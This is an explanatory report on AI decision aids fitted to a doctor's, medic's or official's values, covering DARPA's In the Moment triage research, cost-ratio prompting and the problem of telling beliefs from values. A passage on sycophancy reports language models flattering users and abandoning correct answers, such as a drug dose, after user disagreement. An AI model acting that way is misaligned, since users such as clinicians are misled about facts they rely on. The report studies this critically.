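# AI decision aids fitted to the user's own values, and the risk that they confirm the user's biases

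## The question and the ideas it rests on

A decision aid is software that gives a person a recommendation, a forecast or an argument while the person keeps the final decision. In patient care this software is called clinical decision support, and public officials use similar tools to judge risks and rank cases. Nearly every such decision involves a trade-off, because acting on more suspected cases also means acting on more people who turn out to be fine, and people settle that trade-off differently. One response is value alignment to a person, in which a particular doctor, medic or official can choose or adjust an aid until it weighs goods and harms as they would. It is unclear whether such an aid still helps its user decide or only confirms what the user had already decided.

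Two doctors can agree about the facts of a case and still reach opposite decisions. For example, both may think a patient has a 50% chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The usual treatment thins the blood and can cause serious bleeding. One doctor treats because she dreads sending home a patient with an untreated clot, while her colleague holds off because he dreads causing a haemorrhage in someone who never had a clot.

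Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, put a case very like this to 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians. The description gave a 50% probability of embolism and a treatment whose benefits were small relative to its harms. Sixteen would have treated and 25 would not. Participants also marked on a scale how much they would regret failing to treat a sick patient and how much they would regret treating a healthy one. The ratio of the first regret to the second ran from 0.05 to 18.8. On the researchers' model, the doctor with the lowest ratio should treat only when about 95% sure of an embolism, and the doctor with the highest when about 5% sure. The median ratio was 0.98, which puts the decision threshold, the probability above which a person thinks treatment is worth it, almost exactly at the 50% in the description, so one would expect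 the participants to be divided.

The survey was small and its patients were fictional. Such disagreement also mattered little when the balance of benefit and harm was more favourable. At the same 50% risk, 40 or all 41 of the participants would then have treated. But *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, an interview study of doctors in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, also found differences in weighting. The doctors weighed regret over a missed case about three times as heavily as regret over needless treatment, and the weights differed significantly between the countries.

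An aid with one built-in trade-off may not suit both doctors. In the contested embolism case, an aid that used the published figures for benefit and harm would have recommended treatment, against the judgement of 25 of the 41. Raising its cut-off to match those 25 would make it disagree with the other 16. Often the doctor cannot see the cut-off. *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the common arrangement, in which an algorithm computes a probability of disease and recommends follow-up if it passes a cut-off, say 80%, that programmers often set. The doctor sees only the recommendation.

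Fitting the aid to the person seems the obvious remedy. The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, whose work the article presents, compare this to tuning a radio, with a cut-off of perhaps 90% for a patient averse to treatment and a lower one for a patient who most fears a missed diagnosis. But they would rather show the doctor the probability and let doctor and patient settle the threshold. They are also discussing the patient's values, so fitting the aid to the doctor's goes beyond what they recommend.

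An aid's agreement with its user is little evidence that the user is right if the aid was chosen or built to agree. Nickerson (1998) explains in *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the evidence on human reasoning, that an observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a doctor picks an aid because it recommends what she would do, it is about as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, so its agreement should not make her any surer. If the aid takes only her cut-off and makes its own estimate of the risk, its recommendation can still give her some evidence about the clot, but none about whether the cut-off is sensible.

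### Belief and value

That last distinction depends on separating beliefs from values, which a decision combines. A belief is how likely a person thinks an outcome is, and a value is how much the person cares about it. For example, "This patient has an even chance of a clot" is a belief, while "I would rather treat two healthy people than miss one sick one" is a value.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) separates beliefs from values in its model of a radiologist. She acts when her estimate of the odds of disease is higher than the ratio of how bad she considers a false alarm to how bad she considers a miss. The estimate is a belief, and the ratio reflects her values. Evidence can show that her estimate was wrong, but no X-ray can show that she dreads a false alarm too much.

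An outsider who sees only a person's decisions can easily confuse that person's values with their biases. Nickerson recounts a study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead at a walk-in clinic, where doctors estimated each patient's probability of pneumonia. Only about 20% of the patients they placed between 80% and 90% had it. When the researchers asked the doctors to rate the possible outcomes, they rated a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, so they had misjudged the probability rather than chosen to be cautious. An aid that reproduced their decisions would have reproduced this mistake.

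### Four ways for judgement to go wrong

**Automation bias** is following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a doctor shows this bias by discharging a patient because the aid rated her low-risk, although the scan on the desk shows a clot. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) reports that physicians at all levels of expertise often fail to dismiss inaccurate computer advice, and that people who know less about the subject seem more prone to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any tendency to give the machine's information too much weight relative to one's own, and call the opposite tendency automation neglect.

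**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to seek out information, trust it or give it more weight because it agrees with what one already thinks. A physician shows this bias if she suspects pneumonia in the first minute and then reads an ambiguous shadow on the X-ray as support for it. Nickerson stresses that people are usually selective without realizing it, unlike a barrister, who deliberately presents one side in court. He also stresses that people test hypotheses one-sidedly even when they have no personal stake in the answer.

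**Motivated reasoning** is judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants, so it requires a stake in the outcome. For example, an official who launched a housing programme might find methodological flaws only in the unfavourable evaluations. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, is the standard source. It distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of arriving at a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that people with the second goal are not free to believe whatever they like. They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find the material for one. They also fail to notice that their wishes guided the search, so the result feels objective to them. The review long predates configurable AI advisers, but it suggests a particular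 danger in them. A software recommendation looks like a justification that a dispassionate observer would accept, and an aid fitted to the user's values can supply one on demand.

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot is sycophantic if, for example, it gives a doctor the correct drug dose and then withdraws it when the doctor objects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Fanous and colleagues, who found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical queries. In 14.7% of cases, the models moved from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. A fitted aid need not be sycophantic, since it may hold to its user's stated trade-off and still contradict the user about the facts. However, users can find it hard to tell a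 fitted aid from a sycophantic one.

### When the aid disagrees, and when it cannot

Automation bias and confirmation bias can be told apart only when the aid contradicts its user. A doctor with automation bias then defers to the aid, while one with confirmation bias dismisses its advice. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain the difference with an equation in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. A person's final odds are the product of her starting odds, the strength of the evidence in the case and the strength of the machine's output, each raised to an exponent that equals 1 for an unbiased reasoner. An exponent above 1 on the machine's output produces what they call anchoring bias, a blind reliance on the machine that other researchers have studied as automation bias. An exponent above 1 on the starting odds produces confirmation bias.

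To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose a doctor starts out 75% sure that there is a clot, which is odds of 3 to 1. The aid's output should multiply or divide those odds by 3, and there is no other evidence. Suppose also that each bias squares the factor it inflates, so that a factor of 3 becomes 9.

| How the doctor weighs the two | Her confidence in a clot if the aid's output is "no clot" | Her confidence in a clot if the aid's output is "clot" |
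|---|---|---|
| Without bias | 50% | 90% |
| Too much weight on the aid | 25% | 96% |
| Too much weight on her first view | 75% | 96% |
| Too much weight on both | 50% | 99% |

In a doctor who has both biases, they cancel out when the aid disagrees with her and compound when it agrees. Fitting the aid to the doctor moves cases from the middle column to the right-hand one, where the biases no longer offset each other. Even the unbiased 90% is too high if the aid has copied her beliefs along with her values. If it were certain to agree with her whatever the truth, the right answer would be the 75% she began with.

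People seem to miss this kind of overlap. Agarwal and colleagues gave 227 professional radiologists the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them, and their average diagnostic quality did not improve. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, so automation neglect was the more typical fault in this group. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Everyone in that experiment used the same AI, and the judgments of an aid built to resemble its user would presumably overlap more with the user's own.

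A chatbot can reinforce a user's first guess even if the user is unbiased. Batista and Griffiths imagine a perfectly rational person who sees some initial evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells it to a chatbot. The chatbot replies with examples drawn from a world in which the hypothesis is true. The user takes them for examples from the real world and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. When Batista and Griffiths average over all the hypotheses a user might have voiced and all the examples the chatbot might have produced, each hypothesis ends up exactly as probable as it was at the start. Users as a group have therefore learned nothing, even though each has grown steadily surer of the hypothesis she first voiced.

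They then tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the hidden rule, that all three numbers are even, while a chatbot supplied more sequences over three rounds. Participants did best when the sequences were random examples of the rule, chosen without regard to their guesses; 29.5% found it. When the chatbot chose sequences to fit the participant's guess, 8.4% found the rule, and with an ordinary, uninstructed chatbot, 5.9% did. With sequences chosen to contradict the guess, 14.1% found it, though the difference from 8.4% could be due to chance. A five-minute puzzle is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a hospital, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter.

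### How a person comes by a like-minded aid

A person can **pick one aid from several**. A medic might compare triage aids with different priorities and keep the one whose recommendations seem right. The nearest psychological evidence concerns human advisers. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods and then showed them three other people's estimates. *Echo Chamber Confidence*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the study, quotes the instructions. In half the trials, participants were told that the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. In the other half, they were told that the estimates were among the closest in the pool to their own. Only the estimates chosen for closeness raised people's confidence, even though people knew how they had been chosen. Participants bet on their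 answers in 58% of those trials and 42% of the others, though their judgements were less accurate when the estimates were chosen for closeness. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt later separated two possible causes, the advisers' agreement with one another and their closeness to the participant, and found that closeness accounted for most of the effect on confidence.

A person can also **set the aid explicitly**, by moving a dial or answering questions. Creel and her co-authors suggest a short survey in which patients respond to statements, such as that they would rather risk surgical complications than miss a cancer. This method asks about values directly and doesn't change the estimate of risk, so in principle it keeps beliefs and values separate. It relies on people knowing their own trade-offs and acting on them. In the contested embolism case, the decisions of 31 of the 41 doctors matched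 the regrets they reported, while the other ten chose against their own stated weights.

The aid can also **learn from past behaviour**, inferring the trade-off from what its user has done before. This asks the least of the user, who may not know it is happening, but it also transfers the most from user to aid, because past decisions reflect skill as well as preference. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) modelled radiologists' pneumonia diagnoses and estimated that differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in their decisions. Software that attributed all of that variation to values would treat a radiologist's poor skill at detecting pneumonia as a considered view about how bad it is to miss a case.

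## How an aid is fitted to one decision-maker

The most developed attempt to fit software to one person's judgement is In the Moment, a programme announced in 2022 by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research. Its first subject was battlefield triage, in which a medic with several casualties decides whom to treat first. Researchers measure how a particular medic makes such choices, turn the result into a set of numbers and steer an AI system until it chooses in a similar way.

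DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the programme's call for proposals, asks for algorithms that can make these decisions without human supervision, but a system that only gave advice could be fitted in the same way. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, lists decision support among the possible later uses.

### Why DARPA fits the system to a person

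Developers usually train and test software against known right answers, but DARPA argues that triage often has none. It defines a difficult decision as one where trusted decision-makers frequently disagree, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values make the choice hard. Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, said in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) that "one-size-fits-all risk values won't work" for the military, because situations change quickly and commanders' intentions change with them.

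DARPA's other reason is responsibility. The founding document describes a hypothetical colonel, trained as a trauma surgeon, who runs a combat support hospital. This officer would probably have to answer for every decision made there, including those made by an automated system, and so would only use a system that decided much as the colonel would.

The second argument seems stronger to me than the first would to a sceptic, because experts can disagree even when a right answer exists.

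Chan and colleagues, for instance, attributed much of radiologists' disagreement about pneumonia to differences in skill. Turek's own comparison has the same difficulty. Radiologists draw different boundaries around an organ on a scan, and researchers accept an algorithm's boundary if it falls within the radiologists' range. But the organ has a real edge, and some radiologists come closer to it than others. The test shows only that the algorithm differs from the radiologists no more than they differ from one another, not that every boundary in the range is equally good.

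DARPA's main safeguard is to use people whom the military already trusts with critical decisions. In the founding document, the expected reference pool is perhaps three to five such people. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for a related call for proposals, also limits the attributes of interest to those that shape an expert's decisions apart from competence and expertise, such as values, how much information the expert needs before deciding, and how the expert handles uncertainty. Only the first is clearly a value in this report's sense, since a medic who decides on too little information may simply be making a mistake. According to the same document, no standard set of attributes exists and the research should find ones that predict trust, but an attribute could predict trust without deserving any respect.

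### From choices to a profile

The measurement starts with probes, which are questions that force a choice within a scenario. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes one that measures how strongly a medic prioritises the number of lives saved. It shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. A high scorer might treat several moderately injured patients, while a low scorer gives scarce supplies to the most critically injured one.

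The researchers first summarised each attribute as a single number. This worked badly, because alignment scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1 even for decisions they had written to match the target perfectly. They switched to a curve that shows how often a person leans each way and how much their answers vary. They drew the curve with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each observed answer and adds the bumps together.

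Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario to draw a good curve. They used fewer, and about 12 per attribute proved too few for a detailed curve. They later used a larger group's answers to estimate how likely a person with a given level of an attribute is to make each choice, which let them estimate a new medic's level from a few choices. This saves the medic time, but it makes the profile depend partly on how other people behave.

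The attributes changed several times as the programme went on. McVay and colleagues report results for four:

- **Merit focus** is how far someone prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far someone prioritises patients according to how closely they are associated with the medic's own unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far someone prioritises their own safety when triage puts them in danger.
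- **Search or stay** is how far someone prioritises looking for more casualties over treating the ones already found.

The study recruited 75 military participants, most of them combat medics, and reports results for 64. The attribute assessments also predicted behaviour in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which participants treated patients and whom they evacuated. This suggests the profiles capture more than a habit of answering multiple-choice questions.

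### Are loyalty and blame values or biases?

Whether merit focus and affiliation focus count as values depends a good deal on what they are called. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the programme, used six attributes, including fairness, which it defined as treating people the same way regardless of their group, identity or prior actions. By that definition, a medic who favours her own unit is unfair, and so is one who puts blameless patients first. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which tests another steering method on the same six attributes, calls the attributes' high and low settings "target biases".

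Both preferences have some merit. Many people would think a reckless driver has a weaker claim to the last bandage than the pedestrian he hit, and Hu and colleagues relate this idea to justice. A soldier may feel that a medic owes more to the people she serves with.

The case against them is stronger when the patients' medical needs differ. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for the wounded. Merit focus also requires the medic to decide who was to blame, perhaps within seconds and on poor evidence, so a prejudice about the patient could be mistaken for a moral judgement.

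A reasonable position is that an aid may use a medic's preferences about loyalty or blame to break a tie between patients in equal need, but should not reproduce a preference that puts a less urgent patient first. DARPA's definition of a difficult decision supports this, since a case settled by a binding rule has a right answer and so is not difficult in that sense. A useful profile would therefore record how much additional medical need a medic would disregard because of loyalty or blame.

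This problem is smaller for the other two attributes, but they too reflect beliefs as well as values. For example, whether the medic searches or stays depends partly on how many undiscovered casualties the medic thinks there are.

### Steering a language model with prompts

The simplest steering method is an attribute prompt. Researchers define the attribute in the model's instructions, describe what a high or low level of it looks like, and ask the model to choose. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a target, the model chose to treat the thief first and cited the severity of his injuries. With a prompt for high moral desert, an earlier attribute related to merit focus, it chose the other person because he had more "moral merit". The steering worked,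 but it produced the kind of choice that the Geneva rule forbids among wounded soldiers.

Hu and colleagues added a form of voting. To steer a model towards high fairness, they asked it the same question five times with a high-fairness prompt and five times with a low-fairness prompt. Each answer to the first prompt counted as a vote for the option chosen, and each answer to the second counted as a vote against it. This favours an option that the model chooses mainly under the high-fairness prompt over one that it would choose under either.

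The method was tested on 62 triage scenarios, with each option labelled high or low on an attribute. A model that ignores its target scores 50% on average across high and low targets, because any choice that is right for one is wrong for the other. The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 80% for high targets and 76% for low ones with prompts alone, and 83% and 86% with voting. Falcon 7B did no better than chance on average, scoring 58% and 39% with prompts alone, and 47% and 49% with voting.

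These models were small by current standards. The test was also easier than matching a real medic, because the scenarios' writers assigned the labels and designed them to be obvious to people. Some attributes had very few scenarios, such as protocol focus (the tendency to stick to the rules), which had three.

Ravichandran and colleagues later tried attribute prompts on four other models, which averaged between 66% and 75% on the triage data. They also tested Kaleido, a model that estimates whether an action supports or opposes a given value. Its largest version averaged 83% but scored only 50% on fairness.

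### How a score becomes a choice between patients

Prompts leave the final choice to the language model, whose own leanings can affect it. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separate the scoring from the choosing. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, has three steps:

1. The model sees the scenario, all the options, a definition of one attribute and five similar examples that already have scores.
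2. It writes a short justification and scores every option on that attribute from 0 to 1. The process repeats for each attribute in the target.
3. A formula calculates how far each option's scores are from the target and picks the closest option.

The distance is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps on each attribute. In an invented example, a soldier from the medic's own unit drove recklessly and caused a crash that injured both that soldier and a blameless one from another unit. Medic A's target is 0.3 for merit focus and 0.8 for affiliation focus, while Medic B's is 0.8 and 0.4.

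| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from Medic A's target | Distance from Medic B's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the driver first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Treat the other soldier first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

The system fitted to Medic A treats the driver first, and the one fitted to Medic B treats the other soldier. The model needs to score the options only once, and the formula can then apply any number of medics' targets.

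The example also shows some limits of the basic method. The formula has no term for how badly each person is hurt, so medical need counts only if one of the attributes covers it. Every attribute in the target has equal weight, and Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work. If a medic's target is 0.5, options that score 0 and 1 are equally far from it, so the formula cannot choose between them. The researchers excluded such ties from their accuracy figures.

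The tests used two general benchmarks rather than triage. One contained moral questions from an internet forum, with attributes such as care, loyalty and authority. The other contained pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a range of targets, the method chose the right answer 59% of the time on the moral questions and 68% on the chatbot answers, while attribute prompts scored 55% and 57%. Guessing would get half of the chatbot pairs right. The method's gain is modest, particularly on the moral questions.

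Both methods did worse as the target included more attributes. On the chatbot answers, prompting did no better than guessing when the target included all five attributes, while comparative regression still did better than guessing. Prompting also worked poorly with low targets, because the models tended to choose answers that scored high on every moral attribute. Leaving the choice to the formula reduced that tendency.

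Real situations seldom involve every attribute equally. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, which developed these methods, says that the company's newer system also predicts which attributes are relevant to a decision. If both casualties belong to the same unit, for example, affiliation should not affect the choice between them.

Another team in the programme used case-based reasoning instead of a language model. Cohn and colleagues write that the system finds earlier triage decisions with similar medical features and a similar decision-maker profile, then adapts them to the new patient.

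### What the alignment score measures

After steering, Cohn and colleagues compare the system's decisions with the medic's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero, which corresponds to full alignment.

McVay and colleagues found that the steered systems aligned significantly better than unsteered ones on each of the four attributes. They also did better on several two-attribute combinations and on four-attribute profiles taken from real participants. The differences held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. This is the programme's most relevant technical result because it concerns triage and real people's profiles. But the unsteered systems had no information about the medic, so the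 comparison does not show how often a steered system would make the same choice as the medic.

The score also measures how closely a system matches the medic, so a system that reproduced a medic's choices perfectly would get full marks whether or not those choices were good. The programme's further tests measured whether medics trusted aligned systems and would delegate to them, not whether patients would do better.

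### Fitting only the decision threshold

An aid can be fitted more narrowly by telling it how bad each kind of mistake is. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models doing emergency triage, in ordinary language, how many times worse it was to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly. The probability threshold for referral is one divided by one plus that ratio. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the model should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

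The researchers asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then worked out which cost ratio best explained each model's recommendations and compared it with the ratio they had requested. GPT-5.4 followed the requests closely even with minimal reasoning, as did the DeepSeek models when they reasoned first. The ratios for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed in the right direction but by less than requested, especially at the extremes. Those for GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed when the models answered without reasoning.

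When no ratio was stated, priorities varied between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. So a language model that nobody has fitted also has a hidden cut-off.

This approach separates values from beliefs better than an attribute profile does, as does the patient survey that Creel and her co-authors suggest. The model's probability can still be wrong. Most of the models ranked patients well by risk but gave poorly calibrated estimates, so a stated risk of 9% might not mean that nine in a hundred such patients have an emergency. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital review a sample of its own cases and choose the cut-off that best achieves its intended trade-off. Their evidence comes from written cases, so it does not show how well this would work with patients.

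### Kohane's Human Values Project

Isaac Kohane, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard Medical School, wants to know whose priorities medical AI already reflects. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) recounts one of his examples, a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. GPT-4 recommended hormone treatment when prompted to act as a paediatric endocrinologist, but argued for refusing the treatment when prompted to act as an insurance representative.

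*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international effort to collect the evidence needed to judge such differences. Its main component, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what professionals and lay people decide in many clinical situations and what they think the decision should be. Recording both would help in fitting an aid, because people do not always endorse their own habits. According to Harvard Magazine, the project aims to compare models' decisions with those of communities in rural India and in Chinese and American cities, and to test whether adjusting the models brings them closer to local values.

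An earlier experiment shows that giving a model someone's past decisions need not make it decide more like that person. For *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Kohane decided which patient should be seen first in each of 200 simulated pairs, and three models then judged the same pairs. He measured their agreement with him using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Without examples, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.17 and Gemini Advanced 0.23. After Kohane gave them 100 of his other decisions, GPT-4o rose to 0.26, but Gemini fell to 0.14 and Claude to 0.05. Repeated runs varied by about as much as these changes, and the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of which model is best.

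*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin, Kohane and colleagues, 2026) measures a decision-maker's values more systematically. The researchers gave 25 physicians and 12 language models 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that favoured different values among autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm and justice. They labelled each option +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 for one on which it is neutral. They then used a regression to estimate the weight on each value that best explained a person's or model's choices.

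The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Each model usually answered a given case the same way every time, even when the case divided the physicians. Most models' overall priorities fell within the physicians' range, so each of those models resembled a plausible doctor. But a hospital that used only one model would apply the same priorities to all its patients, which is an argument for letting users adjust the model.

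The study also shows that one person's priorities are hard to measure. Even after 50 dilemmas, the researchers could statistically distinguish only 11 of the 25 physicians from someone who weighed all four values equally. The other 14 may weigh them equally, or 50 answers may be too few to tell. When other physicians relabelled the options, they agreed with one another 59% of the time and with the original labels 70% of the time, mostly because they differed over whether a value was involved. A profile built this way therefore depends on someone else's judgment of which values each option involves.

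### Instructions, memory and past decisions

Most people who personalise an AI system do it with much simpler tools. In 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users write standing instructions and can carry information from earlier conversations. A doctor could write "I would rather order ten unnecessary scans than miss one clot", which is close to the prompts Yamin and colleagues tested. An assistant with memory may also pick up preferences the doctor never meant as instructions.

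These features lack a measured profile or an alignment score, so a user cannot easily check whether an instruction changed only the trade-off. Models can also misjudge when personal information is relevant. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a small model that considered a user's creativity relevant to a simple factual question. Further training taught it to leave the factual answer alone, while rewording the prompt helped only slightly. In a medical aid, the equivalent mistake would be to let a doctor's known caution raise the estimated probability of disease.

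*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a more controlled form of personalisation, which starts with a user's scores on a values questionnaire. For each request, a classifier rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies that rating by the user's score. It then steers the model towards the one or two most important values for that request, because using more diluted the effect and risked making answers less coherent. If no value is relevant, it does not steer the answer. This would address the creativity problem if the classifier correctly identifies purely factual questions.

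In the Moment is still research, and DARPA's 2025 call described the related work on measuring people as fundamental research. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) reports that the programme's second phase extends the methods to cyber defence, where the trade-offs are between keeping data confidential, accurate and available. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) applies the methods to a civilian decision, choosing health insurance. Kitware has made its code public, so others can build fitted aids without waiting for the military to adopt one.

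## When fitting values also copies errors

Some simple arithmetic shows when fitting an aid to a doctor improves its advice and when it copies her mistakes.

### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability p of being sick. Treating a sick patient does an amount of good B, and treating a healthy one does an amount of harm C. Treatment does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

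which is true whenever p is above the threshold

t = C / (C + B)

Only the ratio of B to C matters. This is the rule behind Yamin and colleagues' triage prompts, written in different symbols.

Dr Lind thinks the benefit of treating a patient who needs it is nine times as large as the harm of a needless treatment, so her threshold for treating is 1/10, or 10%. Dr Moss thinks it is four times as large, so his threshold is 20%. Both agree that 100 patients each have a 15% risk. If one unit is the harm of one needless treatment, treating them all does 15 × 9 = 135 units of good and 85 units of harm by Dr Lind's weights, but only 60 units of good and 85 of harm by Dr Moss's. An aid should therefore advise Dr Lind to treat and Dr Moss to hold off, though neither doctor is biased.

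A shared cut-off of 15% would give Dr Lind bad advice about patients whose risk is between 10% and 15%, and Dr Moss bad advice about those between 15% and 20%.

But the ratio depends on facts as well as values, because B and C depend partly on things like how well a drug works and how often it causes bleeding. If Dr Lind came to believe that needless treatment did twice as much harm as it does, her threshold would rise from 10% to about 18%. An aid that only asked for her threshold would copy that mistake.

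### A mistake recorded as a preference

Suppose Dr Lind also underestimates the risk in younger patients by half. When a young patient's true risk is 20%, she thinks it is 10%. Her values haven't changed, but she now treats young patients only when their true risk is above 20%.

A developer fits an aid to Dr Lind's past choices and gives it an accurate risk calculator. In those choices, she starts treating young patients at a true risk of 20%, so the aid stores that figure as her threshold for them. When a young patient arrives with a true risk of 15%, the aid recommends no treatment. Dr Lind was already inclined to withhold treatment, so the aid seems to confirm her judgement.

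Yet by her own values, she should treat this patient. Among 1,000 patients like this one, 150 are sick. By her weights, treating all 1,000 would do 1,350 units of good and 850 of harm, so treating none of them is as bad as giving 500 needless treatments. An aid with the same calculator and her real threshold of 10% would have correctly recommended treatment, contrary to her judgment.

If the developer fits a single threshold to all her patients, the threshold will be between 10% and 20%. The aid will then also advise against treating some older patients, whose risk she had judged correctly.

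### Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

Many combinations of beliefs and values produce the same decisions. In the table, a third doctor, Dr Reyes, thinks the benefit is only one and a half times the harm but estimates every risk at double its true value. All three doctors treat young patients at the same point.

| Doctor | Benefit compared with harm | Error about risk | Treats above a true risk of | Should treat above, by the doctor's own values |
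|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 4 to 1 | None | 20% | 20% |
| Lind | 9 to 1 | Halves it | 20% | 10% |
| Reyes | 1.5 to 1 | Doubles it | 20% | 40% |

Economists call this the identification problem. Tsakas (2023) gives a general version in *Belief identification by proxy*. For any set of choices explained by some beliefs and values, we can change the beliefs and rescale the value of each outcome so that every expected value stays the same. For example, at her switching point Dr Lind believes the risk is 10%, so she expects 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 units of good and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units of harm. A doctor who believed the risk was 20% and used weights of 4.5 and 1.125 would get the same two results. The ratio of those weights is 4 to 1, the same as Dr Moss's.

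The usual way around this problem is to assume that a person values things equally whatever turns out to be true. This assumption is hard to defend in medicine, one of the fields where Tsakas says the problem arises. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, conceded in a letter that the problem was serious but was willing to live with it until someone found a better approach.

Some theorists have replied that it doesn't matter which explanation is true, since they all predict the same choices. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, answers that people often need someone's actual beliefs for another purpose. An investor, for instance, wants to know what a property expert expects house prices to do, not whether the expert will buy a house. Likewise, a decision aid that only imitated Dr Lind could use either explanation, but a useful aid combines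 her values with a better estimate of risk, and then it matters whether her threshold is 10% or 20%.

Computer scientists face the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from their actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this work with its counterpart in economics and counts the unknowns in a model of a person making a series of decisions. With ten possible situations and two actions, the person's choice probabilities supply only 10 numbers to determine 211 unknowns, which describe their beliefs, rewards and patience. The paper also shows that two sets of rewards can predict identical behaviour under the original outcome probabilities but different behaviour once those probabilities change. Replacing Dr Lind's risk estimates with a calculator's changes these probabilities, so a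 perfect fit to her past choices does not guarantee good advice.

These methods can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But drivers soon find out how long a route takes, so their beliefs are probably roughly right. A doctor may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home, so her mistaken beliefs may go uncorrected.

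Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more pessimistic result. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Dr Lind's record therefore fits both a rational doctor with Dr Moss's values and a doctor with Dr Lind's values who misjudges risk. It even fits a doctor who wants the opposite of what she achieves and fails every time.

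Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, because one of the simplest is that the person is perfectly rational and wanted exactly what they did. Watching the person in more situations may not help either. They conclude that a developer has to make assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

Their argument is limited because its measure of simplicity depends on the choice of a "reasonable" computer language, which they admit nobody has managed to define. Any sensible developer would also rule out the explanation that a doctor always achieves the opposite of what she wants. But the problem remains in Dr Lind's case, because the other two explanations are both plausible and lead to different treatment for the same patient.

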